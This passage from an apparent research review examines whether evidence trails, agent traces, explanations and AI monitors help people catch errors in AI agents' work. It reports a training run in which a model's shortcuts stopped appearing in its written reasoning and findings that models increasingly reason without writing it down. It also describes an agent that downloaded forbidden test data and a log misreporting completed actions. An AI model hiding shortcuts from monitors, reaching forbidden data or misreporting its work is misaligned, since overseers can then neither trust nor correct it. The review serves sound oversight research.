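The fall in trust was 0.44 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect. The researchers offer several reasons why behaviour didn't change. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and new answers took around 90 seconds to arrive. Over half mentioned the time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Learning a crowded new interface may also have taken attention away from editing. Some people may have come to trust the AI more and others less, leaving the average edit unchanged. Participants also never learned whether their edits had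 fixed anything, so they couldn't tell when their doubts were justified.

The measure of reliance may also be a reason, because it counts how many words people changed. Someone can correct a serious error by changing one number, or rewrite a whole paragraph and leave the error in. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't count the errors participants caught, and 26 people are too few to rule out a modest change. Their experiment shows that claim-level links can make people more sceptical under time pressure, but whether those people review the text better is still unknown.

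A structured display can also reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. Everyone had links and a search panel, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group also saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

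People with the diagram searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they were also less likely to click the links. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. Accuracy was about 65% in both groups. The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 5, but they didn't check outside evidence more often. The same model had written both the answer and the diagram, so the diagram wasn't an independent check on the answer.

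### Clinicians and AI-written notes

Professionals have more knowledge than these volunteers and more reason to be careful, but the studies of clinicians cited here are small or indirect. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of medical notes written by AI, cites a software vendor's preprint in which clinicians without assistance found errors in 6.2% of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the software was right, the clinicians missed most of the faulty notes. But some of its findings may have been false alarms, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the result.

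*CARE* (2026) describes software that compares an AI's summary with the original record and flags important sentences the summary left out. In a randomised test, three clinicians read records and summaries with and without the flags and marked what they thought was missing. Their own detection of omissions rose by 9.9 percentage points with the software, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. All three clinicians co-wrote the paper, and the records came from benchmark tasks, not patients in their care.

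Pointers from a source to its summary could flag material that the summary omits, such as a drug allergy. Ordinary citations let a reader check what the summary includes, but they can't reveal an omission because the summary has no statement to link from.

Good drafts don't necessarily save time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work but, when asked, reported no significant time savings; the study didn't measure time directly. The researchers suggest that a physician who is responsible for a report has to check all of it, however few errors it contains.

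### Which features go with better judgement

The table puts the studies side by side. An arrow separates the result without the feature from the result with it.

| Study | People and task | Form of pointer | Errors caught | Time | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 308 adults, hard factual questions | Three links | 22% → 32% without an explanation, 17% → 23% with one | 53 → 83 seconds on wrong answers | Confidence rose |
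| *HoT* | 63 students, mathematics and reading | Highlights made by the model | 72% → 55% | 62 → 47 seconds | Not reported |
| *Show me the evidence* | 208 adults, fact-checking | Two documents on the same page | 64%, with no comparison group | Limit of five minutes a claim | No difference between explanations |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 192 adults, medical questions | Links for everyone, plus a diagram | 53% → 49% | No significant change | Confidence fell |
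| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 researchers, editing drafts | Matched claims instead of quotations | Not measured | About 20 minutes a task | Trust fell, confidence unchanged |
| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 adults, rating a screenshot | Source icons | Not measured | Not compared | Very small effects |
| *Human Trust in AI Search* | Large US sample, AI search | Links and citations | Not measured | Not reported | Trust rose, even with bad links |
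| Ding and colleagues | Users of a question-answering system | One or five citations | Not measured | Not reported | Trust rose, even with random citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students, nine chatbots | Each chatbot's own references | Not measured | Not reported | Satisfaction mostly high |
| *CARE* | Three clinicians, medical summaries | Flagged omissions | Up 9.9 points, not significant | Not compared here | Not reported |
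| *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation* | Three physicians, 24 reports | AI drafts for review | Not measured | No significant saving reported | Not reported |

Giving people access to accurate, relevant sources is the best-supported way to help them judge answers better. The evidence comes mainly from one preregistered experiment, in which the gain was at most about ten percentage points. That experiment is good evidence about members of the public answering hard factual questions, but weaker evidence about anyone else.

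There is also reasonable evidence that a fluent explanation reduces the benefit of showing sources beside it. Explanations made people accept more wrong answers in one randomised experiment and open fewer documents in another. Kim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, putting the sources above the explanation. In the classifier report, the reviewer would then see the row of the results table, with its column heading, before the agent's account of what the row means.

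People seem far more likely to read evidence on the same page than to open links to other sites, but this compares separate experiments with different tasks. The participants who opened nearly everything were acting as fact-checkers, with little else to do. Quotations are promising because they also appear on the same page, but less evidence supports them. Highlights save time, but in the one small experiment here they reduced the number of errors caught by more than a careful reviewer should accept.

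Fok and Weld's argument about easy checks explains part of this pattern, because people look at evidence more when doing so is easy. But a feature can also make people feel they have finished checking, as the highlights and the diagram may have done, and then they save time by checking less. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to give reviewers the same faulty reports with a link to a whole file, an exact extract or no evidence, and count both the errors they catch and the sound work they reject.

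## Whether traces and explanations help people find errors

Checking sources doesn't reveal every error in an agent's work. For example, the agent may guess a missing price or stop reading halfway down a page. To catch these errors, a reviewer has to look at what the agent did, which a trace is meant to make possible.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, ran the three small studies that come closest to testing whether traces help people find errors (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). People with a full trace often missed errors. A redesigned trace helped them find errors faster but not more often, and made them more confident when they missed one. Every participant had some kind of trace, so the studies can't show how people would have done without one.

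### What people missed in a full trace

The researchers used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. As it works, it displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

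| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Most of the mistakes were small steps with large effects. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

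The failed pizza order involved a different kind of error, because the log itself was wrong. It listed three items as added, but the cart contained two. The participant read the log and believed it. They could have found the mistake only by checking the log against a second record, in this case the cart.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked only at the final answer, or looked further only if something seemed odd. Some had doubts but didn't pursue them. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

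People also disagreed about what counted as an error. One participant saw that the agent had returned five of six recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Others changed their goals after seeing the first results. When scoring, the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard would have produced more failures.

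### Three shorter versions

In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, judged runs that had already finished. The researchers made three kinds of summary, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a written justification of the answer, with citations to the screenshots
- a specification, which listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made

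The full trace was always available beside the summary. Each person judged three outputs with each design, two wrong and one right. They could also answer that they didn't have enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. The table's counts are calculated from the study's percentages, and its d′ and c values include the correction for small tests.

| Design | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs accepted | Minutes on wrong outputs | d′ | c |
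|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 | 2.14 | 0.70 |

People caught more errors with citations than with the flowchart because they were readier to reject an output. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, was the same with both. With the specification, they caught more errors and had higher sensitivity than with either.

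These differences could easily be due to chance, since only three judgements separate each row from the next. Even if the judgements were independent, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had errors that were easier to catch.

People took the longest with the specification and consulted the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from the extra time and from consulting the trace. Eight participants ranked the designs by how well they supported checking, and the full trace came first by a small margin, even though people in the first study had missed a lot in it.

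### A reasonable process taken as proof

The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong output was that the agent's process made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others cited the evidence displayed, including one who accepted a wrong result because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of."

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong, and a flowchart of the steps may not reveal the error. To compare aquarium prices, an agent should visit the website, find the prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract. A flowchart of the failed runs could show exactly those steps without showing that the agent guessed the youth price. A flowchart of the classifier project could hide an error in the same way. A careful team would train a model, run it on held-out images and count the correct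 labels, and the flowchart would look the same if 1,100 of those images had leaked into the training set.

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an output is right if wrong outputs often have one too. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of right outputs and 85% of wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable-looking process should then lower their estimate of the chance of an error only from 10% to about 9%.

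An unreasonable process is more informative than a reasonable one. One task required checking whether a reviewer of a hiking trail had a child, and a participant correctly rejected an output because the flowchart had no step for this. People also felt lost without some account of the process, and several complained that the specification was too detached from it. Reviewers need to see the process, but they should use it to look for missing or doubtful steps.

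### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant action and screenshot. The interface also highlighted key passages and linked to the original websites.

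Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the standard trace and four with the new interface. They had about five minutes per output and could use the web freely. Half the outputs in each set were wrong. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
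|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds per output | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Seconds when they caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants made slightly more correct decisions with the new interface because they rejected fewer sound outputs, not because they caught more errors. The study's averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs with each interface, and that they rejected two sound outputs with the standard trace and none with the new one.

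The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people who accepted a correct output rated their confidence at 5.05 on average, while those who accepted a wrong one rated it at 3.64, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. A company that sends hesitant approvals to a second reviewer would no longer be able to use confidence to pick out the ones likely to be wrong.

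The intervals are wide, and only the last one excludes zero, narrowly. That interval is also based on just 11 missed errors with each interface. The new design could substantially improve or reduce accuracy, and a study of 12 people from one company isn't enough to tell which. The speed gain is also uncertain, and the largest figure covers only the errors people caught.

The check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, following the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly described a requirement as met, the interface gave it a green check mark, which made the false statement easier to see and perhaps easier to believe. In a real product, software would have to write the annotations and would add its own mistakes, so the design may work less well there than it did in the study.

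Participants also tended to check whatever had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Earlier experiments on explanations

These results resemble a decade-old problem in research on AI explanations. Most of that research concerns simpler systems, such as classifiers that recommend an answer and highlight the words that led to it. Early studies seemed to show that explanations made people and AI more accurate together.

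Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone identified fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI did so 87% of the time, and the two together 75%. With a gap that large, anything that makes people accept the AI's advice more often will raise their accuracy, even if they don't understand the explanation.

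Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law-school admission test. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a pilot, explanations increased people's acceptance of wrong AI answers by less when the system also highlighted words that favoured the other answer, presumably because people then considered it.

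Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations can help even without a device that forces people to think. Like Fok and Weld, they focus on effort. They argue that people have the most to gain from an explanation when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Long agent traces are often hard to check. In the Magentic-UI studies, people with free use of a browser sometimes found it simpler to repeat the work.

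*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

What mattered more was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for three tasks, two of which show the contrast:

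| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, an evidence trail will help most when the reviewer could have done the work, and will help less when a novice reviews an expert agent. However, their pooled scores measure overall performance, and an oversight team may care far more about catching errors.

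Newer studies test generative AI. In an experiment with a simulated chatbot, Kim and colleagues found that explanations again made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. A larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 results. In those results, though, systems that gave explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

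That finding deserves some weight, but it doesn't show that explanations caused the gains. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the analysis was exploratory. The gains were also larger where the AI alone was better than the person, so the problem that Bansal and colleagues identified could apply here. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Their main results match the 2024 ones: people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

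### Persuasive, correct or faithful

Experiments on explanations often measure whether people accept an answer. That is only one of three properties that matter to a reviewer.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | People accept the answer because of the explanation | Compare acceptance with and without it, for right and wrong answers |
| Correctness | The explanation is true and justifies the answer | Check it against the evidence |
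| Faithfulness | The explanation describes what the system did and why | Compare it with an independent record, or change an input and run the system again |

Any of the three can occur without the others. A clear, confident account of how the classifier reached 91.2% may persuade everyone even though the classifier got three guesses per image. If the agent defends its learning rate with a sound technical argument but copied the number from a forum post, the explanation is correct but unfaithful. An agent that writes "I couldn't find the youth price, so I estimated it" has given a faithful account of bad work. That last explanation is the most useful to a reviewer looking for errors, although it is probably the least persuasive.

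Kim and colleagues similarly note that a chatbot's explanation normally gives reasons why the answer is correct, which may not be the reasons why the model produced it. They think chatbots explain themselves by default because people prefer longer responses and developers train models on people's preferences. Psychologists have likewise found that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Such training can therefore reward explanations that are neither correct nor faithful.

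Faithfulness matters most when the question is about the agent's conduct, such as whether it looked at the test images while tuning the classifier or why it dropped a training run.

### Whether written reasoning counts as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can look like direct evidence of why an agent did something. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes it as very useful to safety researchers but not always faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

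Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for finding errors. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

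A reviewer who searched the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that the model was behaving better when it was behaving worse. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and wasn't part of training any production model, and Google cites it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Reviewers usually can't tell how a developer trained a model, though.

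The reasoning remained informative even at the end of the run, since it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts. Suppose one output in ten involves a shortcut, the reasoning mentions a shortcut only when the model took one, and the reviewer notices every mention. If the reasoning contains no mention, the chance of a shortcut falls from 10% to 1.2% at the first rate of omission and to 3.9% at the second. A mention is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the lack of one is that the model took none, and the reviewer can't tell how much stronger without knowing how often the reasoning omits shortcuts.

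Models also need to write out less of their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models the institute had tested was about six minutes.

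When a model must write out its working to solve a problem, a reviewer has something to follow. But if it can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing any of it down, important steps may be missing from the trace, so a short or tidy trace doesn't mean that the decision was simple. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that some of the properties that let reviewers follow a model's reasoning are weakening faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, though it describes its own measures as imperfect.

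Reviewers should therefore treat an agent's written reasoning as testimony. It can show them where to look, and they should follow up immediately on any admission it contains. They can check an independent log to confirm that the agent ran a test it mentions, but only reruns can check its stated reason for choosing a learning rate. A company should keep the reasoning in the bundle, label it as the agent's own words, and not base any claim on it alone.

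### What to show a reviewer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results favour three additions to a trace, although the studies never tested any of them separately.

The agent's assumptions come first because people rarely noticed them in the full trace. In the second study, participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Asking users about every small choice would tire them, so listing the assumptions at the end is a reasonable substitute. But a short list can mislead, and two people in the third study suspected that some assumptions were missing when an output listed few or none.

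Reviewers also need to see what the agent looked for and didn't find. An ordinary trace shows the evidence behind an answer, so gaps are easy to overlook. One participant preferred the specification because it "showed what it seemed to be unable to find", while the other designs conveyed unwarranted confidence in the results. A trace should also separate "not found" from "contradicted", because a missing price requires another search, while a wrong one needs to be corrected.

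Finally, each requirement should link to the exact step and item that bear on it. This lets a reviewer start from a short list and still reach the details. For the classifier, the display might contain:

```
REQUIREMENTS
score counts only the single best guess     see results.csv, column heading
both classifiers saw the same images        see the two predictions files
no test image was in the training set       unknown: log has no comparison

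ASSUMPTIONS
learning rate from a forum post is suitable     see training script

NOT FOUND
results of any other training run               searched the run log
```

The third requirement would lead the reviewer to the two lists of images, where the leak is. In the example, the first two requirements have links instead of check marks, so the reviewer opens the evidence before seeing a verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that check marks contributed to false confidence, and propose testing their interface with features that make people think before accepting an answer.

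An agent that never considered leakage wouldn't include it in a list of requirements like this one, and if the harness didn't record a training run, the search wouldn't find it. The company can reduce the first problem by writing the requirements itself before the agent starts, when there is no result to defend. Finding unrecorded runs requires a record from outside the harness.

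## Whether AI reviewers can read the trail for people

Even a well-organised trail can hold more than anyone has time to read. Some researchers therefore want AI reviewers to read it and bring people only the few decisions that need human judgement, each with its evidence. For the classifier, an AI reviewer might read thousands of log entries and report only that 1,100 test images are also in the training set, with links to both file lists.

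Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent's records to be read by audit agents, which are AI models that answer a scientist's questions from the stored record. They write, "Transparency makes a trace available, auditability makes it interrogable". *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a similar pairing at Google, in which one system builds chains of evidence as it does research and an automated audit checks the integrity of AI-written papers.

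So far, AI reviewers seem very good at checking a given claim against a well-organised record but much less reliable at deciding what a person should see.

### Checking claims against three agents' records

Queen and colleagues tested how much the form of a record matters to an AI auditor. Three research agents had each built a program to classify stars whose brightness varies: DiscoveryAgent, a rival system called Kosmos, and a coding agent that received repeated prompts to continue. The researchers took 50 claims from each agent's final report and had Claude models falsify 25 of them. They did this for five different selections of 25. Some falsifications changed a number, while others removed a caveat or described a validation test that never took place. Three OpenAI models then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

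The score was F1, which counts both kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

With DiscoveryAgent's record, the largest auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.965, or roughly two mistakes in 50 claims. The smaller Terra and Luna models scored slightly lower. All three did worse with the other agents' records, and the gap between Sol and the smaller models widened. Given only the reports, Sol scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that called every claim false would have scored 0.667, so Sol evidently missed most of the false claims when it had no record to check them against.

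Some of the misses show why the other records were harder to use.

| Record | Falsification | Auditors that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Data coverage in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In an output that the summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos | Rate of confusing two rare classes cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In notebook output, not the main results table |
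| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | Among summaries that mixed several model versions |
| Coding agent | Warning about reusing validation data removed | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

In each case the evidence was in the record, so these auditors failed to find it or connect it to the claim. This supports the idea that organisation matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The three agents did different research and made different claims, so the falsifications differed too. To address part of this, Queen and colleagues had AI graders rate the difficulty of each falsification without being told which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage held at equal difficulty. But they didn't test the parts of their system separately. A cleaner experiment would store a single run in three ways and give all three versions to the same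 auditor.

DiscoveryAgent's record also contains written summaries of its findings after each round, so an auditor may be able to catch a falsified number by comparing it with the agent's summary, without looking at the data. That works here because the researchers falsified the report and left the record alone. If the agent itself had miscounted, the summary and the report would contain the same wrong number. Queen and colleagues say that the scores measure how well errors in traces are detected, not whether the science is correct.

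### Faults that nobody planted

The audit agents also found real problems. In one case, DiscoveryAgent was predicting how mutations affect proteins and had been instructed not to obtain the test data, but an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of it. The team returned DiscoveryAgent to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the relevant web addresses, and tightened the limits on which files it could reach before rerunning it. The team then used audit agents to check that the new rounds hadn't accessed the test data. It also excluded Kosmos from this comparison because Kosmos had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

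In a genetics project, an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, treating every gene beginning with "CD" as related. This made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. The record described the method accurately, with no falsified entries, and finding the fault took some knowledge of biology.

These cases show that an AI auditor can trace a problem to its source and that a good set of checkpoints reduces the work needed to fix it. They can't be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed.

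### Choosing what a person should see

Checking a list of claims is easier than reading a long record and working out which decisions matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for the harder job. AgentMonBench has three tasks, each with 100 examples from software engineering:

- **SpecGAP:** the researchers delete several requirements from a program's specification, and the AI monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers. One deleted rule, on how to score unanswered questions, could reverse a ranking of models.
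- **SilentSwap:** the specification stays the same, but the researchers change five behaviours in the code in ways that the existing tests don't detect. For example, a score that required an exact match might now accept a similar meaning.
- **FeedbackTrace:** the monitor reads a real session between a user and a coding agent, up to the point where the user objected to something. It has to name the decision that the user should have been asked about, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup.

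Sun and colleagues also propose a way to organise the material, which they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program builds it by fixed rules:

1. It cuts the code or session into small pieces of evidence, keeping the original text and location of each.
2. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity. For code, a group holds a condition, an operation and a result. For a session, it holds what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported.
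3. It gathers these groups by function or task and links them where there is an explicit connection, such as one function calling another.
4. For code, it shows the monitor the parts that match the specification, along with their immediate neighbours. For a session, it arranges everything by task.

In the classifier project, the request for a better classifier, the evaluation run and the statement "91.2% correct" would then appear together, even if hundreds of entries separated them in the log.

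Eight models tried each task with the original material and with the graph. The table shows averages of the study's scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Task | What the monitor had to do | Original material | With the graph | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Name the missing rules | 0.35 | 0.40 | 7 of 8 |
| SpecGAP | Locate the code behind them | 0.39 | 0.48 | 8 of 8 |
| SilentSwap | Explain the changed behaviour | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7 of 8 |
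| SilentSwap | Locate the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 8 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace | Name the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 7 of 8 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 8 of 8 |

The graph helped models find evidence more than it helped them understand it. It made no difference to how well GPT-5.6 Sol explained the changes in SilentSwap. With the graph, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was slightly worse at naming missing rules, and GPT-5.6 Terra was slightly worse at naming decisions. The scores for naming and explaining depend on two AI judges, which disagreed in 8 of 48 comparisons about whether the graph had helped.

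The scores are low for a system meant to read the trail for people. In FeedbackTrace, the best models with the graph cited correct evidence in 61 of 100 sessions, although they had been told that every session contained a decision to find. The AI monitors, too, did worse on long records. Without the graph, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third. The graph raised the average on the longest third by about 11 points.

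A real monitor also has to recognise when there is nothing to report. Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 FeedbackTrace sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. The d′ and c figures are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Monitor | Material | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% | 0.11 | −1.23 |
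| GPT-5.6 Luna | Graph | 94% | 84% | 0.56 | −1.27 |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K3 | Graph | 58% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Graph | 54% | 16% | 1.09 | 0.45 |

With the original sessions, all three AI reviewers could barely tell the sessions that needed attention from those that didn't. The graph improved each reviewer's sensitivity, but with 50 sessions of each kind, some of the gains could be due to chance. Even with the graph, Luna flagged 84% of the sessions that needed no attention, so a person relying on it would have to look at nearly everything.

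Better retrieval alone won't fix this. When the researchers traced three models' failures in the two code tasks, they found that the relevant evidence had been on display in roughly 70–80% of them. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor always has the evidence because it receives the whole session. In these cases, the models misjudged what the evidence meant, much as people did with agents' traces.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks twice, with and without the procedure. In one task, a new configuration classified 90 of 120 validation examples correctly, compared with 86 for the old one. Codex adopted the new configuration when it ran without the procedure. With the procedure, it traced the 80 added training samples, found that 8 were altered copies of validation examples, reported the leak and kept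 the old configuration.

That is close to the fault in the classifier bundle, so the result is encouraging. But the researchers chose tasks with known problems, and the procedure included checklists and automatic prompts as well as the graph, so the graph may not explain the result. None of these experiments tested whether the monitor's findings helped people make better decisions. FeedbackTrace also includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, but a monitor would be most valuable for the ones users miss.

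### How a polished account affects an AI reviewer

AI reviewers often receive the author's account of its work along with the evidence. Chen and colleagues found that a confident account made some reviewers reject good work, rather than miss errors as one might expect.

They gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the review excerpts shown always included one that exposed any violation. The researchers changed only the assistant's account of its work, which was either absent, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of every requirement, or that walkthrough plus a claim to have double-checked one particular requirement. That claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The table pools the four versions across all five models, with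 excerpts that didn't name the restaurant they described.

| Assistant's account | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion shifted far towards rejection. The shift came mainly from three models, made by MiniMax, Google and Alibaba. Two Claude Opus models showed only small increases, which could be due to chance. Alibaba's Qwen model rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the longest one. Its confidence was about the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so confidence couldn't be used to filter out the wrong rejections.

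Labelling each excerpt with the restaurant it described greatly reduced false alarms. With the longest account, Qwen's fell from 96% to 65%, Google's Gemma's from 58% to 30% and MiniMax's from 75% to 54%. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, and this reason disappeared when labels were added. This is good evidence for exact evidence pointers, which also link each item to what it is evidence about.

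Longer accounts still increased false alarms in those three models after the labels were added. About half of the remaining reasons they gave were that no review had confirmed a requirement, as though anything unproven must be wrong. A reviewer that reasons this way can find more unproven items in an account that lists more checks.

False alarms matter because people have to check them. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong at the company whose agents produce 2,400 a day, and an AI reviewer catches nearly all the errors. If it also wrongly flags 4% of the sound claims, people have about 210 claims to check, which takes roughly 52 hours at 15 minutes each. If it wrongly flags 60%, they have nearly 1,500 claims to check, which takes about 370 hours.

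The effect went in the opposite direction from the one Kim and colleagues found in people, who accepted more answers when they came with explanations. But the tasks were very different, and no people judged Chen and colleagues' items. Chen and colleagues' study also can't show whether a polished account would help hide a subtler error, because the evidence was always visible and almost every error was caught. A sensible precaution is to have the AI reviewer examine the claims and evidence before it sees the author's account.

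### Shared blind spots

Models learn from similar data and often by similar methods, so a reviewer may miss the same errors as the author. If the author misses a share p of its errors when checking its own work, and the reviewer would miss the same share, then

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p),

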